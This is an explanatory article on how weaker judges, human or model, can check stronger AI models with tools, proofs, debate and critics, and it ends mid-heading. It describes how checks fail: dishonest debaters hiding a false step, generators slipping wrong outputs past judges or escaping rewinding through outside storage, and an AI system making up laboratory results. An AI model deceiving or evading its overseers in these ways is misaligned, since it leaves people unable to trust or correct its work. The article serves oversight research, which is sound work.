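# Tool-assisted verification of stronger AI models by weaker judges

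## What it means for a weaker judge to check a stronger model

Tool-assisted verification means judging an answer by doing more than reading it, such as running code, searching, calling a solver, comparing the answer with an answer key, or passing a formal proof to a small program that checks it line by line. The practice is old, but it became a question in AI safety because the person grading a language model's work may be less able than the model. Developers train models partly by grading what they write, and decide how far to rely on them in much the same way. For example, someone may have to decide whether to use a large program that they could not have written.

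In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike (2023) drew the problem as a graph with two lines. As AI improves, the difficulty of the tasks it takes on rises, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably grade does not. He expected training on human ratings to start failing somewhere past the point where the lines cross. His example was a model that writes an entire codebase with subtle bugs. People are bad at finding such bugs, but if a second model points to a line and an input that breaks it, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it.

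The generator is the system whose output is being judged. The judge is the person or model that accepts or rejects the output, and here it is less capable than the generator. (Complexity theorists call them the prover and the verifier.) A critic is a model that argues for or against an output to help the judge, like Leike's bug-finder. A check is any procedure that ends in acceptance or rejection, and a tool is whatever the judge uses to carry it out. Every check compares an output with a specification, which states precisely what the output must satisfy. "Two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051" is a specification. Much of the difficulty in checking comes from requests that are not precise enough to be specifications, such as "a good essay on the causes of the First World War".

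### The gap between producing and checking

The hope that a weaker judge can check a stronger model rests on the generator–verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a correct output and checking one. Factorisation is an extreme example. Finding the factors of 8,051 means trying one prime after another, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication, and the judge doesn't need to know how the generator found them. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering them from the product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

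A program is harder to check. The judge can run it, without reading it, on inputs whose correct outputs are known, but a program has to work on every input and tests cover only a few. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) gives the example of a function that should decide whether a whole number is prime. The only test is whether it returns "true" for 3, so a function that returns "true" for everything passes.

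Essays and research plans are hard to check. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. A research plan is also slow to test, and if it fails after two years, the cause may be bad luck. Judges can still assess such work, some much better than others. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes the check in these domains as an approximate quality judgement, which raises the expected quality of the outputs selected but guarantees nothing about any particular one.

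When checking an answer is easier than producing one, the difference is the work of searching for the answer. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes, anyone who can check answers can also, in a sense, generate them, by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. The P versus NP question in complexity theory is whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search. Psychologists have long known of a similar asymmetry between recall and recognition, which *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists among the idea's precursors.

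None of this makes checking easier across the board. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the opposite intuition to people who think a lot about NP problems, and NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check in the first place. Wei's example of near-equality is the sum of two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer often means doing the addition again. The gap can even reverse when many answers would do. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) takes the task of producing two graphs (networks of points and lines) that are not the same network drawn differently. That is trivial: give one of them an extra line. But if someone else hands over an arbitrary pair, nobody knows a method that settles every case quickly. (The paper calls this checking problem NP-hard, which is more than anyone has proved.)

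On very hard mathematics, checking a solution does seem to be easier than writing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models each graded their own solutions step by step, and on all but a few problems the share of steps they graded correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. But each judge was as strong as the generator, so a weaker judge might not do as well.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

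The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses the statistical terms for these errors, false positives and false negatives. A check with no false acceptances is sound, and one with no false rejections is complete.

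The most common error depends on the kind of check. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the mathematics answers these programs accept are correct, but they accept an average of only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, that average falls to between 35 and 58%. Test suites tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, 80-fold, pass rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%.

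Tests can also reject good work, usually because they were written with one particular solution in mind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The rate for all 500 should be lower, since the audit targeted problems likely to be flawed. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that gives its function any other name crashes on import. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of its tasks are broken, with some tests so strict that they reject working code and others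 so thin that they accept incomplete fixes.

Neither rate captures a third problem, which is a specification narrower than what the judge wants. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review patches that the benchmark's automated grader had scored as correct. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the review covered 296 AI-written contributions, and that about half of those that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers also reject some human patches, so METR adjusted for that using their verdicts on the original human fixes.

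### What a small error rate does on hard tasks

Both rates are conditional on whether the output is right, but the judge needs to know how likely an output is to be right given that it passed.

Suppose the judge does the obvious thing with a cheap check, which is to have the generator try again and again and take the first output that passes. Let *p* be the chance that a single draw is correct and accepted, and *q* the chance that it is wrong and accepted. Draws that fail the check drop out and only cost time. So each draw ends the process with probability *p* + *q*, and the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

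*p* / (*p* + *q*).

Now hold *q* at 0.02 and make the task harder.

| *p* (correct and accepted) | *q* (wrong and accepted) | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | Average draws until one passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 33% | 33 |

The check accepts wrong outputs at the same rate in the bottom row as in the top one. But correct outputs are rare in the bottom row, so most of the outputs it accepts there are wrong.

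More attempts do not fix this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula for the chance that the judge ends up with a correct output after *N* draws. In the notation used here, it is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*, the chance that at least one output has passed. This second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the result cannot exceed *p*/(*p* + *q*). In the bottom row, after 100 draws, there is a 95% chance that something has passed and a 63% chance that a correct output has passed. But the judge cannot tell the accepted outputs apart, so it ends up with a correct one only 32% of the time. Iyengar shows a similar plateau in real data with majority voting. On a set of competition mathematics problems, voting over answers from a small open model stayed near 43% accuracy, though with enough samples at least one answer was right on 98% of the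 problems.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether the ceiling predicts measured improvement. They paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as judges and let each solver retry up to ten times. The predicted improvement tracked the measured improvement more closely at ten attempts than at three, as expected of a limit.

The calculation is easier in odds. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows in two lines from Bayes' theorem that a check multiplies the odds of correctness by a fixed factor, the share of correct outputs it passes divided by the share of wrong outputs it passes. Suppose a check passes every correct output and one wrong output in 35. A generator that is right 30% of the time starts at odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by 35 gives 15 to 1, which is the 94% in the table. A generator that is right 1% of the time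 starts at 1 to 99 and ends at about 1 to 3, or 26%. The table's 33% is slightly too high because it holds *q* fixed, whereas a generator that errs more often gets more wrong outputs past the same check. To get back to 94% with the 1% generator, the check would have to pass no more than about one wrong output in 1,500.

If the factor is 1, acceptance carries no information. The model judges in *Trust but Verify* (2026) came close to this on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, where their verdicts fell to near chance. False rejections also matter because they reduce *p*. A check that also rejected half of the correct outputs would lower the top row of the table from 94% to 88% and the bottom row from 33% to 20%.

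The false acceptance rate can also rise as the generator gets stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that model judges catch fewer wrong answers from stronger generators, and Iyengar found the same pattern on three sets of programming problems. A stronger generator is right more often, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and only measurement can show which effect is larger. Adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. In one of Iyengar's mathematics sets, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges.

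In training, the effect feeds back into the generator. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same dependence on difficulty for a model that learns from its own accepted solutions. It adds that a few attempts at a very hard problem usually produce nothing that passes, so the problem drops out of the training data. With many more attempts, a solution eventually passes and stays in the data, and it is quite likely wrong.

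### Computation, information and guarantees

Tools improve these numbers in different ways, and it helps to keep apart what they supply.

Some tools supply computation that the judge could describe but never do by hand, such as multiplying 1,000-digit numbers or running a program on a million inputs. The result is only as good as the judge's choice of what to compute. In the prime-number example, the computer ran the function correctly, but the judge had chosen a poor input, 3.

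An answer key gives the judge information it did not have, without doing any computation. A test suite provides both, since running it is computation and its expected outputs are information. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with its tests included, from those that a judge can check only with privileged information, which the judge has and the generator lacks, such as the official answers to a mathematics competition. Wei treats both answer keys and good test suites as research done in advance to make every later check easy. A weak judge can use a key only if somebody was able to do that research, and for a task beyond every available expert there may be no key.

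A few tools provide a guarantee. Proof assistants such as Lean let people or models write theorems and proofs that a machine can check. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each finished proof. If the kernel is correct, *q* is zero for the statement as written. Every accepted proof is then correct, however rarely the generator succeeds, and a low *p* only means that more attempts are needed. The guarantee depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable, and it covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one.

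*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a verifier: its acceptances must track the truth, it must take far less computation than generating a candidate, and a generator trained against it must not be able to learn to get false claims past it. The paper identifies only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games as meeting all three. Program execution qualifies in a narrow sense. The machine runs the code correctly, but the SWE-bench audits show that much can go wrong in the tests people build on top.

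Two lines of work from before 2025 addressed weak judges who had no tool that could settle the answer. In sandwiching, researchers choose a task on which a model outperforms ordinary people but not experts, have the ordinary people supervise the model with some form of assistance, and let the experts grade the result. Leike objected that this works only where trustworthy experts exist. Weak-to-strong generalisation, from an OpenAI team, skips the checking and fine-tunes a strong model on a weaker model's unreliable labels, in the hope that the strong model learns the intended concept without the mistakes. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls relying on this a "leap of faith" for tasks that nobody can evaluate.

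Four kinds of evidence bear on how much tools can help a weaker judge. Complexity theory has theorems about what a limited verifier can establish by questioning a far more powerful prover. Controlled experiments have weak judges, human or model, evaluate stronger generators' work on questions with known answers, and count the errors. Checkers in real use, such as proof kernels that now check AI-written proofs and scoring programs that certify new constructions, provide evidence from far stronger generators than most experiments use, but without a control group. The fourth kind is argument, mostly over whether work such as alignment research has a specification that anyone could check it against.

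## What complexity theory proves about weak verifiers

Suppose a generator multiplies two matrices, A and B (square tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns), and returns a matrix C as the product. The judge could check C by redoing the multiplication, which takes about *n*³ steps by the schoolbook method. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes about *n*² steps. The judge makes a random column *r* of *n* zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each entry. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times *r*. If C is correct, the two always agree.

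If the generator's product C is wrong, A times B times *r* and C times *r* agree for some choices of *r* and not for others. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the generator writes 51 instead of 50. When *r* is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the judge misses the mistake. When *r* is (0, 1), A times B times *r* gives (22, 50) and C times *r* gives (22, 51), so the judge rejects C. Two of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s expose the mistake.

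When C is not the product AB, at least half of all vectors *r* of 0s and 1s expose the error by making A(B*r*) differ from C*r*. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a short proof. Let D = AB − C, and suppose its entry in row *j* and column *k* is not zero. Choose each entry of *r* by a coin toss, and fix every toss except the *k*th. Switching that toss from 0 to 1 changes the *j*th entry of D*r* by a non-zero amount, so at most one of the two settings can make the entry zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. Each new round with fresh coin tosses halves the bound, which falls to 1 in 1,048,576 after 20 rounds.

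For 20-by-20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues count 11,700 additions and multiplications for five rounds of checking, compared with 15,600 for direct multiplication. The gap grows with matrix size. At *n* = 1,000, twenty rounds take about 120 million operations, while direct multiplication takes about 2 billion.

The bound holds for every wrong C, so a stronger generator is no more likely to get one accepted, as it can be with a model judge. Eleven rounds are enough to meet the standard of accepting at most one wrong output in 1,500, which was needed for a generator with a 1% success rate. The bound requires only that the generator commit to C before the judge tosses the coins.

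The test works because it spreads an error out. If a product has a million entries and one is wrong, a judge who recomputed entries at random would have to check half a million for an even chance of finding the error. Multiplying by a random column reveals it half the time. Much of the theory of weak verifiers consists of ways to spread a small error so widely that almost any random check would reveal it.

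### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, which theorists defined in 1985, the judge can question the generator, unlike Freivalds' judge. The judge can toss coins, but its running time can grow at most polynomially with the length of the problem. The generator has unlimited computing power. An honest generator must be able to get any true claim accepted. Soundness here means that the judge has at most a small chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the generator uses.

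Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that such a judge can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether White can force a win in a board game on an *n*-by-*n* board, if the rules limit the length of the game. Working out the answer may take exponential time. Theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

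The main tool in the proof is a way to check a sum that is far too long to add up. Suppose *g* is a formula in 30 variables, none raised to a power above 3. The generator claims that the values of *g*, over all of the about one billion ways to set the variables to 0 or 1, add up to *H*.

1. The judge asks for the same sum with the first variable left open. The answer is a polynomial *s* in one variable, and four numbers are enough to describe it.
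2. The judge checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *H*.
3. The judge picks a random number *r* and asks the generator to justify the value *s*(*r*). This is a claim about a sum over the remaining 29 variables, so the two of them go back to the first step.
4. After 30 rounds no variables are left. The judge works out *g* at the 30 random numbers and compares.

If *H* is false, the generator has to send a false *s* to get past the second step. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so unless *r* is one of those points, the generator is left with another false claim. At the end, the judge computes the true value. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and if that prime is above a trillion, the judge accepts a false *H* with probability at most 90 in a trillion.

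### When the computation has to ask a person

In the last step, the judge puts a number like 48,213 into a formula whose variables were meant to be 0 or 1. This works only because the judge has the formula, and oversight tasks often include steps with no formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract, where a person has to say whether each passage is acceptable. A lawyer can judge any passage the computer shows her, but she can't judge one whose letters have been replaced by numbers like 48,213.

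Theorists model such a step as an oracle, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle might stand for human judgement, the web or a laboratory experiment. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold whatever the oracle is. Shamir's theorem does not relativize. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

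Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient protocol with a single generator can relativize for every computation. Intuitively, suppose a computation asks a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer flips the result but has no effect on the other questions, so the judge has to check every answer. Theorists have to add an assumption to get any further.

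### Debate

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), adds a second model. The judge asks a question and the two models give opposing answers. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then the judge picks a winner.

If the debaters make no statements, the judge can settle only the questions it could have answered alone. It can settle every question in PSPACE if they make a polynomial number of statements and both play perfectly. In the board game, for example, the debater who claims that White wins plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge needs to know only the rules to see who won. If both play perfectly, the one who gave the right answer wins. The argument still works if applying the rules means consulting a person, so this theorem does relativize.

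Perfect play can take an exponential amount of computing, which no real model has. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only about as much computing as the task itself. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps, some of which ask a person. One debater states what the computer's memory holds halfway through. The other has run the same computation, so it can check this statement. It disputes the first half if the statement is wrong and the second half if it is right. They repeat the procedure on the disputed half until, after 20 rounds, one step remains. The judge checks that step, consulting a person at most once. The dishonest debater loses even if it has far more computing power. The 2023 paper also covers human answers that vary at random, as long as small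 shifts in them change the result only slightly.

This debate method works if the honest debater can run the whole computation. But many arguments correspond to computations that nobody can run. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the resulting "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is false, and the honest debater can't tell which.

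Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime without finding a factor, and so knows the claim is false. The dishonest debater then splits the claim in two: there is no factor in the lower half of the range, and none in the upper half. At least one of these statements must be false. But a debater who could always tell which one could keep halving the range until they found a factor, and nobody knows how to do that for large numbers in a reasonable time. The judge therefore sees the honest debater object without being able to say which statement is wrong.

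In prover–estimator debate, which the same three researchers published in 2025, the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then has to show that an estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves down to a disputed subclaim, and so on until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge. If the flaw is hidden too well for the prover to find either, the prover can't show that the estimates are wrong.

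The guarantee depends on a stability assumption: small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning can violate it. When an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to be true, the conclusion is certain if every step is certain, but only 37% likely if each step is independently 99.9% likely. An error of a tenth of a percentage point per step is too small for anyone to notice, but it is enough to change the conclusion.

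All of these protocols need an honest debater. According to Chen and colleagues, the two models must have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them must be truthful. The 2018 paper states that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Experiments with human and model judges have tested how far that holds, but no theorem proves or disproves it.

### Doing without the honest debater

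Chen and colleagues replaced the second debater with the assumption that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They consider this assumption natural when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that flips when a few answers change doesn't mean much.

Random checking works because, with robustness, a false result requires many false answers. In their shortest protocol, the generator runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It sends the judge a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that commits the generator to one version of the record. Then it gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, run with the recorded answers, produces the claimed output. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the generator reveal them, and asks the oracle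 those questions directly.

If ε is 5%, the judge asks 40 questions, whether the computation used a thousand answers or a million. The result can be false only if more than 5% of the answers are false, and 40 random picks miss all the false ones about 13% of the time. Running the check three times lowers this to about 0.2%.

Because it uses a hash, the protocol is sound only against generators that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions without the hash, which are sound even against a generator with unlimited computing power. But in those versions the judge's work grows with the number of oracle questions and with the depth of the computation (its longest chain of dependent steps).

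Their other setting assumes that the oracle behaves like a low-degree polynomial, as in the long sum above. The generator commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers, and the judge checks them against the oracle at a single random point. One question to the oracle is enough because different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point. Any database can be rewritten in this form, but computing its value at a random point generally means combining all of its entries. The single question therefore saves the judge work only if someone the judge trusts does that computation, and a person acting as the oracle can't answer it at all.

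*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robustness assumption and removes the cryptography. The method relies on the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. The generator works out a long encoded proof but does not send it, and the judge then saves the generator's state. To read each position of the proof, the judge restores the saved state and asks for that position alone. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the generator does no better than if it had written out the whole proof in advance. Guan and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if the generator has any storage outside the restored state. If the generator is an AI agent that can write files or send messages, the judge would have to restore or block those too.

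They also built and ran the protocol. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million such guesses. The judge needed a median of 74 to 80 of them for an error probability of about one in a trillion, because the vote is robust. Around 31% of the guesses would have to be false to change the outcome, so a random pick misses the false ones with probability 0.69, and 77 picks almost never all miss. The generator did about 60 times as much work as running the computation would take.

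This experiment tests how much work the protocol takes more than how useful it is. Guan and colleagues picked images whose votes were robust. They also note that a judge could estimate a majority vote by sampling about the same number of guesses without a generator. The protocol would be needed for computations that choose later questions based on earlier answers, but the experiment included none.

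The remaining paper, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026), is about verifying claims without revealing private information. Suppose a company's AI system designs a drug and claims that it passes a set of laboratory tests. A partner wants to verify the claim, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. The paper proves that no protocol allows this kind of private verification for every computation that uses an oracle (here, the laboratory tests), even if the judge may spend as much time as the computation itself or more. The molecule might pass every test, or the AI system might have made up its results. These two cases differ only in the test results for that molecule, so a judge who never asks about it can't tell them apart, and a judge who does ask has to know the structure. The proof extends to debate.

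The impossibility result no longer applies if the oracle digitally signs its answers. The generator can then prove that it holds a complete set of signed answers leading to the claimed result, without revealing them, and the judge doesn't have to ask the oracle anything. This is also a third way around the problem of the million yes-or-no questions, and it requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. But the oracle has to sign every answer the generator uses. If the oracle is a human expert, the expert still has to make all of those judgements, so the method saves only the judge's time.

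| Protocol | What has to hold | Questions the judge puts to the oracle | Generator's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, robust computation | Changing a fraction ε of the answers leaves the output the same; the generator can't break the cryptography | About 2/ε | Polynomial in the size of the computation |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | The oracle behaves like a low-degree polynomial; the generator can't break the cryptography | 1 | Polynomial |
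| Guan and colleagues | Robust computation; the judge can restore the model's whole memory | Proportional to 1/ε | Proportional to the computation, about 60 times as much in the test |
| Chiesa and colleagues, signed answers | A trusted signer for every answer; secure hash functions | None | Polynomial |

### A judge who makes mistakes

In all of these protocols, the judge is an algorithm that carries out each check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person, who may make mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check the person does incorrectly, so its chance of passing a check is at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person starts with an evidence value of 1, divides it by this bound after every passed check,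 and rejects the claim at the first failure. If the person accepts the claim once the value reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5%, whatever the model says during the checks.

With Freivalds' test and a person who is right about 99% of the time, five passed checks bring the value to about 30, compared with about 15 for four. Each further check adds another chance of rejecting a correct product by mistake, and a sixth would miss Zhang and colleagues' target of accepting at least 90% of true claims. A person who multiplied the matrices directly would make an error about 6% of the time, missing the 5% target. This comparison depends on assumptions about how difficult each task is. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, it also meets both targets.

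Random checking works much worse for a conference schedule, because nothing in a schedule spreads out a conflict the way a random column spreads out a wrong entry. Suppose a schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If one requirement fails, a random draw finds it only 1% of the time. With an organiser who is right 90% of the time, the evidence value reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes that many is practically zero, so it would be better to go through all 100 requirements once.

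Free-form questioning doesn't come with a bound. Zhang and colleagues simulated it by having one model question another about its answers, without prescribed checks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted 32.1% of the larger Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers and 25.0% of its correct ones.

### Where the theorems stop applying

Chen and colleagues' contract example doesn't fit their own robustness assumption very well. If a contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only when every passage is, changing one answer can change the verdict. The computation is then robust only for ε below 1 in 1,000, and the judge would have to ask about more than 2,000 passages. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority. But with eleven readers per passage, changing six of the 11,000 answers can flip the verdict, which is a smaller fraction than before.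 A program with one security hole has the same problem. Robustness suits questions whose answers depend on many judgements together, such as whether a report is mostly accurate. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. In the digit experiment, Guan and colleagues could calculate ε exactly only because the computation was a simple vote.

Most of the theorems also treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. A protocol can show that a model's verdict matches the answers people would have given to a long list of questions, but if people tend to get those questions wrong, the judge will reliably accept a wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues allow for human error, but only if someone supplies a figure for it that holds even when the model presents its answers in a way that makes the check harder. An average success rate from a study would not be enough,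 and nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out the proposed checks reliably.

The largest gap concerns what the judge knows before it starts. In the protocols of Chen and colleagues, the judge has a description of the computation, including the questions involved, their order, and how the answers combine, and lacks only the time to run it. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters argue over the steps of a computation fixed in advance. Prover–estimator debate requires less, since the prover supplies the breakdown into subclaims, but a person must still be able to tell whether the subclaims support the claim. The conference organiser has to write the list of requirements before talking to the model.

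When a task is described as a computation, the theorems bound the chance of accepting a wrong output from any possible generator, including ones that don't exist yet, which no experiment can do. The bound is undefined without such a description, because a wrong output means one that differs from the result of the described computation. Someone who asks a model for a new research direction, for example, can't say which judgements, combined in which way, would make the answer right. Chen and colleagues have no protocol for a judge who doesn't know how to do the task, as opposed to one who is merely too slow, and they name this as an open problem.

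## Experiments with weak judges who have tools or a critic

Unlike a theorem, an experiment can use tasks that nobody has described as a computation. Researchers count a weak judge's mistakes on questions with known answers, then give the judge some help and count again. The judge in every study below is a language model, because a model can grade thousands of answers cheaply. The results may therefore not carry over to human judges.

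### Judges who only read the answer

*Variation in Verification* provides a baseline by testing judges that had no help. Fifteen models attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then every model graded solutions from all 15. The judge saw a problem and a worked solution, but no answer key. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". Fourteen of the models were open, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training, whose count is a rough guide to its ability), and the fifteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

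Judges accepted more of the correct solutions when the problems were easier, but the share of wrong solutions they caught did not vary consistently with difficulty. Case studies suggest one reason judges rejected more correct solutions to hard problems. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers, and on a hard problem its own answer is likely to be wrong, so it rejects the correct one. This approach does not benefit from the generator–verifier gap, because the judge is solving the problem, which is harder than checking a solution.

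The share of wrong solutions a judge caught depended mostly on which model wrote them. To control for difficulty, the researchers used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake. As the judge, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if this judge accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds of correctness by only about 3 (1/0.32) for the weaker generator and 1.2 (1/0.83) for the stronger one. Its acceptance of the stronger model's solutions is therefore almost no evidence that they are correct. The stronger model's wrong solutions tended to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, whereas the weaker model's contradicted themselves.

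Using a more capable judge helps on problems of medium difficulty, where models judged solutions better the better they were at solving the problems themselves, in an almost linear relationship. On hard problems it hardly helps. Each judge's score was the average of the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of wrong solutions it rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. On hard mathematics the score levelled off at about 0.65 however capable the judge was, and on hard knowledge questions it stayed flat. When the generator was strong, replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o made little difference.

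These models are well behind current ones. The researchers also tested models trained to reason at length, which judged better, but the generator's strength still mattered.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found a less compute-intensive way for one model to check another. The second model reads the answer, and the researchers calculate how improbable each word is under that model, so it doesn't have to give a verdict. In their example, Llama-3-8B dates the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942 instead of 1941, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. They measured the signal by the chance that a random wrong answer is more improbable under the second model than a random right one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it averaged 0.73, compared with about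 0.6 for the first model's own uncertainty.

On MMLU, it made no difference how much better the judge was than the generator. A judge of the same size from another family did as well as a much stronger one, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that this is because different families make different confident mistakes. But models of the same size can differ in ability. In one of the best pairs, both models had 7 billion parameters, but the judge answered 72% of the questions correctly and the generator 56%. On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, a stronger judge did help. In one TriviaQA pair, the two models' accuracy differed by a single point and the signal scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

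Gorbett and Jana never tested a judge weaker than the generator, and they expect the signal to fade with weaker judges. They do show that a judge can be useful without being much stronger than the generator, as long as it makes different errors. Their results with different checking methods point to the same limit as the Salesforce-led *Variation in Verification*. Asking the second model whether an answer was right barely beat guessing on MMLU. On grade-school word problems, the best check by a wide margin was to have the second model solve the problem and see whether the answers matched, but this requires a judge that can solve the problem.

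### Judges who can run code or search

Arithmetic is the simplest task for testing the use of a tool. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) had a model with 1 billion parameters check calculations that added and subtracted between three and ten three-digit numbers. For each length, 500 calculations had the right result and 500 had a result that was wrong by at most 5%. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell as the calculations got longer. When it wrote a short Python script that was then run, most of that decline disappeared.

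The model only had to copy the calculation into a line of code. The calculation already specifies what to run, so the judge has nothing to decide, and a tool can make up for any difference in ability between the judge and the stronger model. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model with an interpreter could check sums written by the strongest model in the world.

Word problems are harder to check because the judge has to work out what to compute. Kang and colleagues trained small models to write checking scripts by showing them scripts from GPT-4o mini. The small model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, discarded those that failed its own script, and used a second check to score the rest. On 500 mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model using this method did better than a model eight times its size that answered each problem once. When the task was judging solutions, a 1-billion-parameter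 model with a script also did better than an 8-billion-parameter model without one.

The gains came on problems of medium difficulty and in areas that are mostly calculation, such as algebra and number theory. The scripts made results slightly worse on the hardest problems and also worse in geometry. A script can only reject solutions, so a bad one written by the model throws out correct solutions.

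Kang and colleagues also tested search on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A program fetched three Wikipedia passages for each solution, and the small model checked the solution's claims against them. The small model scored solutions better with the passages than without them, but the gains were uneven because the quality of the passages varied. Results improved a lot when GPT-4o wrote the passages instead, but then the facts came from a stronger model rather than from search.

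The same small model wrote and judged the answers in all of these experiments, so they show that a tool makes a small judge better, but not that the judge can then grade a stronger generator. The generator's strength may matter more with search than with arithmetic. The program used the question and the solution as its search query, and a Wikipedia summary is less likely to contradict a stronger generator's mistakes.

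### Turning one judgement into many facts

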